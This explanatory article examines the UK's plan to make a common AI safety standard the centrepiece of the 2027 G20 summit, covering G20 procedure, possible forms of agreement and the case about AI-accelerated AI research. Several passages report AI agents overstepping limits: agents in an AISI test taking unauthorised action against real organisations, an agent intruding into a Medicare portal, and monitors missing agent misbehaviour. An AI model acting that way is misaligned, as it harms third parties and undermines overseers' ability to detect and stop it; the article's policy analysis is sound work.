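# The plan to make a common AI standard the main theme of the 2027 G20 summit

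## What The Economist reported and how a G20 summit gets its theme

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union discuss the world economy and other shared problems. One member chairs it each year. The United Kingdom chairs it in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to reach an international agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). He calls the intended agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city where the G20's leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November. His main concern is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies lead in building these models, so the plan depends heavily on whether their governments accept it.

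On 5 November 2026 two news agencies relayed an article about the plan from the British weekly The Economist. The magazine, citing Burnham, reported that work on global standards for AI would be the main task of the Manchester summit.

### The report of 5 November

This account of the magazine's article rests on two short news agency summaries. The business news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime) published the first, *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026), which is five sentences long and in Russian. An hour later, the news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 (Sputnik) published a slightly shorter one in Chinese, *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026). Both agencies belong to Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state media group, and the same points appear in both texts in the same order, so they are best treated as a single source.

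Prime quoted one sentence of the article in Russian translation. Its sense, if not its exact wording, is that work on a worldwide set of standards for AI is to become the main task. Prime's editors added the words "of the summit" in brackets and marked them as their own. The Economist may therefore have meant the main task of the whole British presidency, which runs for a year and includes many meetings of ministers and officials before the leaders meet. Prime also wrote in its opening sentence of a single common standard for regulating AI, whereas the quotation is about a set of standards. Because regulation is legally binding and a standard need not be, the choice of word affects what readers think Burnham is promising.

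According to the agencies' summaries, the article reported that AI standards are to be the main business of the summit, and that Britain hopes to mediate between the United States and China. Britain plans to rely on the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier AI models and advises ministers on their risks. The article also reported that Burnham conceded it would be hard to create a framework both countries could accept.

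Little of this was new in November. In September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, Burnham had told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI, citing its relations with the European Union, the United States and China, and AISI's expertise. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed those remarks from Politico. The claim about the main task also has official support. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Burnham committed to putting AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The two Russian agencies are the only sources for the admission of difficulty, but it is plausible. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that on the day Burnham took his proposal to the UN, President Donald Trump had already told the same assembly that he rejected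 a "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

AI can be the summit's "main task" without being its only one. *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), the Cabinet Office's announcement of the venue, gave global economic stability as the purpose of the meeting and did not mention AI, although Burnham had promised the day before to put AI at the heart of the presidency. The title of an article Burnham wrote for Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a magazine produced for the December summit, puts climate next to AI on the 2027 agenda.

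### How the G20 works

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. National leaders have met as the G20 since November 2008, when the financial crisis made smaller groups of rich countries seem too narrow. The African Union joined in 2023. According to the Cabinet Office, the G20's members account for 85% of the world's economic output, 75% of international trade and two-thirds of the world's population. Britain last hosted the leaders in 2009, when they pledged an additional $1.1 trillion to help the world economy through the crisis.

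The G20 has little formal structure for a body of its weight. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or staff of its own. The country that holds the presidency runs the group for a year. Its officials choose the priorities, call the meetings, write the first drafts and chair the talks, then hand over to the next country.

Most of the negotiating happens long before a summit. Each leader appoints a personal envoy, called a sherpa, and the sherpas meet several times during the year. Working groups of officials report to them on subjects such as the digital economy. Finance ministers and central bank governors hold a parallel set of meetings, and other ministers also meet and often issue their own texts. The points that officials and ministers agree on go into a draft of the declaration that the leaders agree at the summit. The sherpas usually settle the last disputed phrases in the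 final days.

The G20 adopts a text when no member objects, without a vote, so one determined government can have a sentence weakened or removed. This is an unwritten custom, and presidencies have not always followed it strictly. In November 2025 South Africa issued a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg although the United States had boycotted the summit and opposed the text. Britain could in principle do the same in Manchester, but a compact on frontier AI without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct authority over many of the leading developers.

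Even a unanimous declaration is only a political commitment. No court enforces it, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. It gains force only if members later change their own laws, budgets or instructions to regulators. Burnham has this process in mind. In his UN speech, as Koopman reported, he compared AI with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then carried them out at home.

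A presidency can therefore set the agenda as it likes but has almost no control over the result. In July 2026, during the American presidency, The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) cited unnamed sources who described a heavily cut programme, with the Miami summit serving as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The United States could make those cuts alone, but it needed every member's agreement for the Carolina Principles, its guidelines on governing AI and other emerging technologies. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all the G20 nations endorsed them on 2 September at a meeting in North Carolina, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The guidelines are not binding and ask governments to hold back from creating new regulators for AI, which probably made them easier to endorse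 than a list of new duties.

The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, has traced how earlier presidencies used their control of the agenda to link AI to their own concerns. Japan, which had the chair in 2019, introduced non-binding G20 principles on AI drawn from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia reaffirmed the commitments in 2020 and stressed the use of digital technology against the pandemic. Italy tied AI to labour rights and a greener economy in 2021. So the G20 has had common principles on AI for seven years, and Burnham will have to show what a compact would add.

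Burnham can therefore more or less guarantee that AI will be on the leaders' agenda in Manchester. His word, in The Economist or elsewhere, is good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that the leaders will agree on anything.

### From the UN speech to the Manchester Compact

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. He has since admitted that he needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. By September, according to Stanciuc, he had told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger".

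Burnham made the plan public on 22 September, in his first address to the UN General Assembly. *PM speech at UNGA* (2026) covered defence and Russian disinformation before AI. He called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and offered Britain as the honest broker that would draw them up, Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The standards were to cover safety and transparency, and Koopman adds access to powerful models. The Cabinet Office announced Manchester as the venue on 23 September, and The Economist's article followed six weeks later.

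The fullest version so far dates from 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of parliament that questions the prime minister. He had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. AISI had also sent him a letter on the growing risks, which it published that afternoon at his request. Burnham told the committee that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to do significant harm, in the words that Barker (2026) quotes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

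The statement that the Prime Minister's Office issued the same day gave the Manchester Compact its name. It also announced a cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair, and an offer to open AISI's expertise to other countries. At its centre are four principles, which Burnham calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want it to do, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
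- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The emphasis has changed since September. Transparency is still included, but human control now comes first. Burnham justified human control by citing the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors without human direction. No guardrail is specifically about access to powerful models, although independent experts could hardly carry out their checks without it.

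All four are general aims. None sets a test for developers to pass or a deadline for reporting an incident, and the statement does not name anyone who would decide whether a company or country had complied. Burnham's office left at least part of this to another document, promising that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

There was no sign of that document by 4 December. Reports since the statement mostly concern the order in which Britain plans to proceed. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is seeking international agreement first and leaving a dedicated British law on AI until later. According to Enikos' summary of the Politico analysis, the presidency's first task is to reach consensus on technical standards for the development of advanced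 AI, with the four guardrails as the starting point. If that is right, Britain wants the G20 to agree on something considerably more precise than the statement of 30 November. Barker thinks the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, while the United States still holds the presidency. A White House official said before the North Carolina meeting that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. If AISI's paper appears on time, the G20 will therefore first consider it at a summit whose host opposes new oversight bodies. Britain takes over the presidency later in December, and the leaders will arrive in Manchester a little over eleven months after the Miami summit ends.

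## What a common standard for AI could be

Prime's summary mentions both a set of standards and a common standard for regulation, which differ mainly in who would have to comply. A set of standards for AI would most naturally apply to the companies that build the models, and would cover matters such as how to test a model before release. A common standard for regulation would apply to governments, and would list what their AI laws should contain. Britain could seek either or both. Burnham's call at the UN for "principles and standards" leaves open which it would seek, and whether anyone would face a penalty for falling short.

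### Six forms an agreement could take

Governments that want to agree on how to handle a technology can choose from several forms, and they often combine them.

| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principle:** a general aim that leaves each government or company to decide how to meet it | Governments, or groups of companies | Usually nobody | Criticism |
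| **Best practice:** the methods that experts currently think work best | Companies, researchers and public bodies such as AISI | The company itself, or a customer who asks | Criticism, sometimes lost business |
| **Technical standard:** a specification precise enough for someone to check whether a product or process meets it | Committees of experts, usually at a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Auditors and test laboratories | Loss of a certificate, and more only if a law or contract requires the standard |
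| **Regulation:** rules that bind by law and carry penalties | Parliaments and regulators | Regulators and courts | Fines, or an order to stop |
| **Treaty:** a written agreement that binds states under international law | Governments, usually with their parliaments' approval | The states themselves, sometimes with international inspectors | Protest, arbitration or retaliation by other states |
| **Mutual recognition:** an agreement by which countries accept each other's checks in place of their own | Governments or regulators | Each country's own authorities | The other countries stop accepting the checks |

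Best practice often comes before a standard. Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, such as being able to help someone develop a biological weapon. The companies share this method, but each sets its own thresholds, so an outsider cannot hold them all to the same test. A technical standard would have to set a common threshold or a common test, and preferably both.

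A law can also give force to a voluntary text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but a company that signs it gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the code, according to a panel summary by AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Similarly, world trade rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary standard can end up in the law of countries that had little part in writing it.

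A technical standard can specify a process or a result. A process standard might require a developer to test each model for hacking ability and keep the records. A result standard might require the model's safeguards to block a set share of dangerous requests in an agreed test. Auditors find a process easier to check, but a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. ISO's main standard for managing AI, published in 2023, is a process standard.

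Who checks compliance with a standard matters as much as what the standard says. In a study of how to make AI companies comply with security standards, the American research organisation RAND described four models. In the first, a government enforces standards on the developers of high-risk models. In the second, it authorises developers to sell to federal agencies, so companies comply to win that business. In the third, an industry consortium certifies its own members. The fourth and loosest is self-regulation, in which the government helps develop the standards and shares intelligence and technical expertise. All four could use the same technical standard, but the consequences for a company that ignored it would be very different.

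### One requirement in each form

Under Burnham's second guardrail, developers should be "quick to report incidents", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office. This is a principle that sets no deadline. A company that told a government about an incident after ten weeks could argue that it had been quick, given how long the investigation took, and nobody could prove it wrong.

A guide to best practice would add advice on how to report quickly. It might suggest that a developer keep someone on duty to receive reports, agree in advance with the authorities on whom to call, and send a short notice before the full account. Developers could use other methods if they preferred.

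A technical standard needs definitions and numbers. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks named some of the gaps to fill, in comments that Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The success of a reporting regime, Baker said, depends on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how it defines an incident. The regime also needs a deadline and a recipient. An illustrative standard might read:

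A developer on the agreed list notifies its home country's AI institute within 24 hours of learning that one of its AI agents has entered a computer system without the owner's permission. The developer sends a full account within 30 days.

An auditor could check this by comparing two times in the developer's records. But the clock starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly will learn late and can still comply. Baker made much the same point, citing an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal, which took months to be detected and disclosed. Baker wants reporting rules to come with oversight of agents as they run. The illustrative standard would therefore need a second clause, on monitoring, which is much harder to write. It would also have to specify whether an agent's failed break-in attempt counts as an incident.

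To turn the standard into a law, a parliament would name an authority, give it the power to demand records, and set a penalty. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes this approach to cyber-security. It requires essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, and it raises the fines. The government may extend this approach to AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that ministers would consider how the bill and the wider regime could help to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

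That would still fall short of a general reporting duty on the companies that build frontier AI. California and the European Union already have such duties, but Britain has none. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the British framework.

A treaty would oblige each state to pass such a law, and perhaps to share the reports it received. An American developer's duty would still come from American law, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. The statement of 30 November did not mention a treaty, but the committee at least wants to examine the idea. With its report, it issued a call for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. "Convention" is a common name for a treaty among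 many states.

Under mutual recognition, a developer would report an incident once, to the institute in its own country, and other governments would accept that report. This only works if they all define an incident in roughly the same way. Companies have an interest in this because they would otherwise face a different form and deadline in every market. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the day before Burnham's UN speech, asks for common incident-reporting protocols and a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other. OpenAI also wants the United States to lead the work.

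### How voluntary standards come to bind

A G20 compact would start as a voluntary text, but several voluntary texts in finance have changed what companies do. The rules on bank capital are the best known.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that has met in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s. In 1988 it agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the rule.

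The Basel Committee's members are the institutions that supervise banks in their own countries, so they can usually put an agreed standard into effect themselves or draft the law that does so. Since 2012 the committee has also compared each member's rules with the agreed text and published a grade. Countries face outside pressure to comply as well, because investors charge weakly capitalised banks more for funding, and the authorities in a large financial centre can restrict banks from countries whose supervision they distrust.

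That last form of pressure was there from the beginning. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint proposal on bank capital. Japanese and European banks needed to do business in New York and London, and their governments preferred negotiating a wider agreement to having the joint proposal imposed on them. The 1988 standard followed within eighteen months. This is an encouraging precedent for Burnham, but Britain then controlled access to one of the two markets that mattered, and it has no comparable power over frontier AI.

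The Basel system is slow, and its members don't always follow the rules. In 2014 the committee graded the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept most of the exceptions behind that grade. In December 2017 the committee completed its reforms after the financial crisis, which were due to start in 2022. Britain later postponed most of its version until January 2027.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven (G7) large rich democracies set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies more on peer review. It has 40 recommendations on what a country's laws and authorities should do. Experts from other countries read a country's laws, visit it, and judge whether its system works, and the task force publishes their report. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". The task force cannot fine anyone, but banks abroad check payments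 to and from a listed country more closely, which makes those payments slower and more expensive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduces the flow of capital into a country by 7.6% of its economic output on average. Pakistan spent four years on the list and changed many of its laws to get off it.

The United States and China belong to both the Basel Committee and the task force, so their rivalry does not rule out common standards. The global minimum tax is a more recent and less encouraging case. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay tax of at least 15% in each country where they operate, and the G20's leaders endorsed the plan. Its designers expected some countries to stay out, so they let others collect the difference if a country taxed a company at less than 15%. But in June 2025, after Congress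 had drafted retaliatory taxes, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main charges, which suggests that a mechanism that works on Pakistan may not work on the United States.

AI shares some of the features that made these standards effective. A few companies build the most capable models, so there are few firms to supervise. These companies depend on advanced chips and large data centres, and whoever controls the supply can attach conditions to it. Governments are also large customers and could choose to buy only from developers that meet a standard, as in RAND's federal authorisation model.

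The biggest gap is the lack of supervisors with legal powers. Bank regulators could already give orders to banks when they began to meet in Basel, whereas AISI has no such power over AI companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. The committee also pointed out that most of the leading developers are beyond the reach of British law.

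Measurement is another difficulty. Bankers argued for years about how to weight risks, but they began with accounts that auditors already checked. There is no equivalent starting point for measuring whether humans can control an AI system. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, says that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. A standard that prescribed one of these techniques could require companies to keep using it after it had stopped working.

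Exclusion is also a weaker threat in AI than in banking. A bank needs other banks every day, so it suffers when they refuse to deal with it. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so the model keeps working even if other countries exclude its developer.

### Where the British proposal stands

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more about its method than about the content of the future standards. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), dated 12 October, presents itself as part of the work that Burnham announced at the UN. AISI says the work is urgent because AI has progressed faster than several of the practices that developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model, and a test just before release would come too late for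 those. The new practices and controls that AISI calls most urgent therefore have to cover development as well.

AISI will first work with developers and others to establish best practice, which "could later inform formal technical standards". It gives no date for any such standards. AISI describes the effort as industry-wide and says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". In the table's terms, the October paper is about best practice. Regulation is outside its scope, although ministers remain free to propose it.

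This modesty suits AISI, which depends on companies letting it test their models, but its expertise is still an asset. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that such institutes are well placed to help write international standards because they have technical staff, international contacts and a government body's power to bring people together. AISI already does some of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes and similar bodies, met in Seoul to continue its work on how to evaluate advanced AI, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links to the resulting document. China was not a member when the network began in 2024, so agreement within the network would not amount to agreement in the G20.

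AISI had still not published the promised details of international standards by 4 December. The primer of 2 December introduces monitoring, a related subject, but sets no requirements. It defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That definition would be useful in a standard on human control, which would also need a test and a pass mark.

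Britain is unlikely to have formal standards ready for Manchester, because the summit is less than twelve months away and ISO says a standard usually takes about three years to develop. Existing standards offer only limited help. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found that standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose AI and are revised less often than companies' own safety frameworks. The older tradition of risk management is still useful, according to the memo, because it has well-tested terms and practices from fields such as aviation and medical devices. AISI could save some time by borrowing those terms.

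A more realistic result for November 2027 is a short set of principles in the leaders' declaration, with a best-practice document attached or mentioned. The leaders could also ask a standards body to turn parts of that document into technical standards by a fixed date. Incident reporting would be a good candidate, because the main choices are about definitions and deadlines, which governments can settle without waiting for new science.

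Washington might find a common technical standard easier to accept than a common standard for regulation, because private auditors and existing national institutes could check compliance without the new oversight bodies Washington opposes. The White House has also accepted the idea of outside audits. In September six American companies signed a commitment with President Trump that covers independent auditing and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment leaves the companies to regulate themselves. If the G20 adopted technical standards on the same terms, auditors would have specific requirements to check, but a company that failed would face no legal penalty unless its own government added one.

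## Human control of AI that helps to build AI

Burnham puts human control first among his guardrails, and it will probably be the hardest to turn into a standard. The statement from the Prime Minister's Office contains three demands. An AI system should behave as people intend, people should be able to detect when it goes wrong, and they should be able to intervene. A system can meet one of these demands and fail another, so each would need its own test.

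One of AISI's own experiments shows that intended behaviour, detection and intervention can succeed or fail separately. In July 2026 AISI set a cyber-security challenge for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and ran it 122 times with several models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, so intended behaviour failed about 8% of the time. AISI's security team detected the problem late, noticing unusual data transfers only after some agents had kept up the activity for a while. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do, so the failure rate is a poor guide to everyday use.

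The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its training software. The agent does so faithfully, but it rewrites so much code every night that nobody can read it all, and the staff would probably miss a serious fault. Or suppose the staff spot a fault at once, but the agent also runs the company's computing cluster. Stopping it would ruin a month's work, which gives them a strong reason not to step in.

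Burnham's phrase "what we want" is vague too. A developer, its customers and the public can want different things. For example, a model that helps a burglar plan a break-in is doing what its user wants. AISI's advice to Burnham refers to what developers intend, which is narrower and easier to test.

### How AI helps to build AI

The guardrail would cover all kinds of AI systems, but Burnham's case for it is mostly about AI research. In a primer published on 30 November, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says that AI agents now write and run code, fix the software that experiments depend on, and carry out the experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation AI research and development (R&D) automation.

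The use of AI to build AI could become self-reinforcing. A more capable model can do more of the research, which can produce a still more capable model that takes over more of the work. Each generation then has more influence on the next. At the end point, which AISI calls recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI would build more capable AI with no human involvement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

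AISI worries mainly that faster research would bring forward dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyber-attacks, and leave less time to measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards.

AISI also accepts that progress could slow down. Writing code is only part of research, and the rest may not get any faster. Suppose people spend six days of a project writing code and analysing results, and the experiment runs on a computing cluster for another four. If AI does the people's share ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 days instead of ten, so it is only about twice as fast. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) makes this argument about AI companies, which still need cluster time, electricity and clean data to test new ideas.

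Diminishing returns could also slow AI progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how much better AI software gets each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling the total effort makes the software more than twice as good, each further doubling in quality arrives sooner than the last. If it makes the software less than twice as good, each one takes longer, so even full automation would not guarantee runaway progress. Eth and Davidson also consider whether researchers would need ever more computing power to find better algorithms, and whether the time it takes to train each new system would limit the speed of progress.

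Other factors tend to speed up progress. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and any discovery that makes models cheaper to run lets it run more of them. Experts at a CSET workshop in July 2025 disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, and CSET warned in its report that extreme outcomes would be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### The argument of AISI's letter

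Burnham's warning of 30 November drew on a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, made a case that comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies now use AI to build their next models.
2. There is evidence that this speeds up development.
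3. Nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence suggests that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems.
4. Therefore, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far the automation would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without people, and they described their conclusion as "highly uncertain" too. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read both passages aloud to the Liaison Committee after Liam Byrne MP asked him about the subject. Burnham then added that, in his own judgement, RSI appeared to have come much closer in recent months. His office's statement that day used the phrase "a dangerous tipping point"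 and left out "highly uncertain".

The first premise has the most support. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the two company figures used in the case. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

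Neither figure measures useful research. OpenAI's figure would rise if its agents ran for longer and achieved nothing, and Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. But hardly anyone disputes that the companies use AI heavily. The sceptics CSET describes accept this, and see AI as an ordinary tool in work that people still direct.

### How much AI speeds up the research

The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from Anthropic. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Californian non-profit organisation that tests frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about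 fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. It relies partly on an index that combines scores from many tests into a single number. METR compared how quickly that number rose before and after October 2025, and the result depended on the method:

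| What METR estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

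METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this figure substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. The limits that O'Shei describes may therefore still lie ahead.

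Outsiders would have struggled to see any of this. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there was one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at the public models could argue this. Readers also have to take part of METR's judgement on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

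Staff impressions are a weaker guide. O’Shei writes that some Anthropic employees have informally estimated a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity, far more than any estimate of the company's overall progress. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

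The second premise therefore probably holds for Anthropic, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence for the industry as a whole is thin because METR's study looked inside only one company. De Zoete and Burnikell claimed only that there is evidence of acceleration, and they are right.

### Whether the loop can close without people

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the concept itself and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Any system that improves itself needs a signal of whether a change was for the better. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply that signal by checking the answer, and companies now train their models on large numbers of such tasks. Salvaggio argues that this training accounts for much of the recent progress, and that tests of the kind METR used measure the same sort of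 ability. Good research also depends on choosing a question and recognising a dead end, which are harder for a computer to check.

Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in support. Researchers asked AI agents to investigate questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without showing them the papers. The people who had written the papers then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio suspects that a closed loop of agents with the same training would converge on the same few ideas.

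This is a good reason to doubt that better coding alone will lead to RSI. The study is weaker evidence about today's agents, because the leading companies have released more capable models since the summer. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, also expressed doubt, telling a World Economic Forum panel that it "remains to be seen" whether the loop can close without a human (quoted in elsiejang1, *Underdetermination at the frontier*).

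AISI's conclusion could still hold despite this objection. A few people choosing the questions for thousands of agents could still speed up research a great deal, and the second premise requires only a faster pace. Those same people might understand less and less of what their agents had done.

### Whether oversight is falling behind

The third premise sets a very high bar. Employers have no way to ensure that their staff consistently act as intended either, and most manage by noticing problems and dealing with them. So the premise supports AISI's conclusion only if noticing problems and dealing with them is inadequate for AI.

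Faisal quotes a warning from De Zoete and Burnikell that AI systems could take over more of AI development while people become less able to monitor those systems. AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI's evaluations have also found that monitoring misses some misbehaviour by AI agents.

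Some of the weakness comes from companies' choices, which more science would not fix. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written papers with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino (*'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026) that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally, which help to build the next ones. A company could correct this quickly if a rule or a customer required it.

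The conclusion compares how fast AI capabilities and oversight improve, but there is good evidence only about capabilities, which METR and others have measured. Nobody has a comparable index for oversight, and automation might speed up both, since AI agents can do safety research too. A gap between them would not necessarily mean immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. AISI's letter is persuasive as a warning about what could happen, but it doesn't estimate the likelihood, so Burnham would be overstating it if he presented the loss of control as the expected result.

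### What the rule would require of a laboratory

Burnham's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Whether this bans RSI depends on whose definition of RSI the G20 adopts. Burnham described RSI as systems building themselves without human control, which the principle forbids. AISI defines it as a process in which no human intervention is needed. The principle might permit such a process if a company's staff watched it and kept the power to stop it.

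The weakest version of the rule would only require a company to have somebody with the authority to switch its systems off, and every company could claim to have that already. The strictest version would require a person to approve everything an agent did. This would remove most of the benefit of using agents, and it might not achieve much control, because people who have to approve thousands of changes a day soon stop reading them.

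A rule could instead apply extra duties once AI had sped up research by a set amount. Anthropic's own safety policy has such a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when its progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had.

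This would be a poor basis for an international standard. Even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If the limit were 2, the choice of statistical method could determine whether a company was found to have crossed it.

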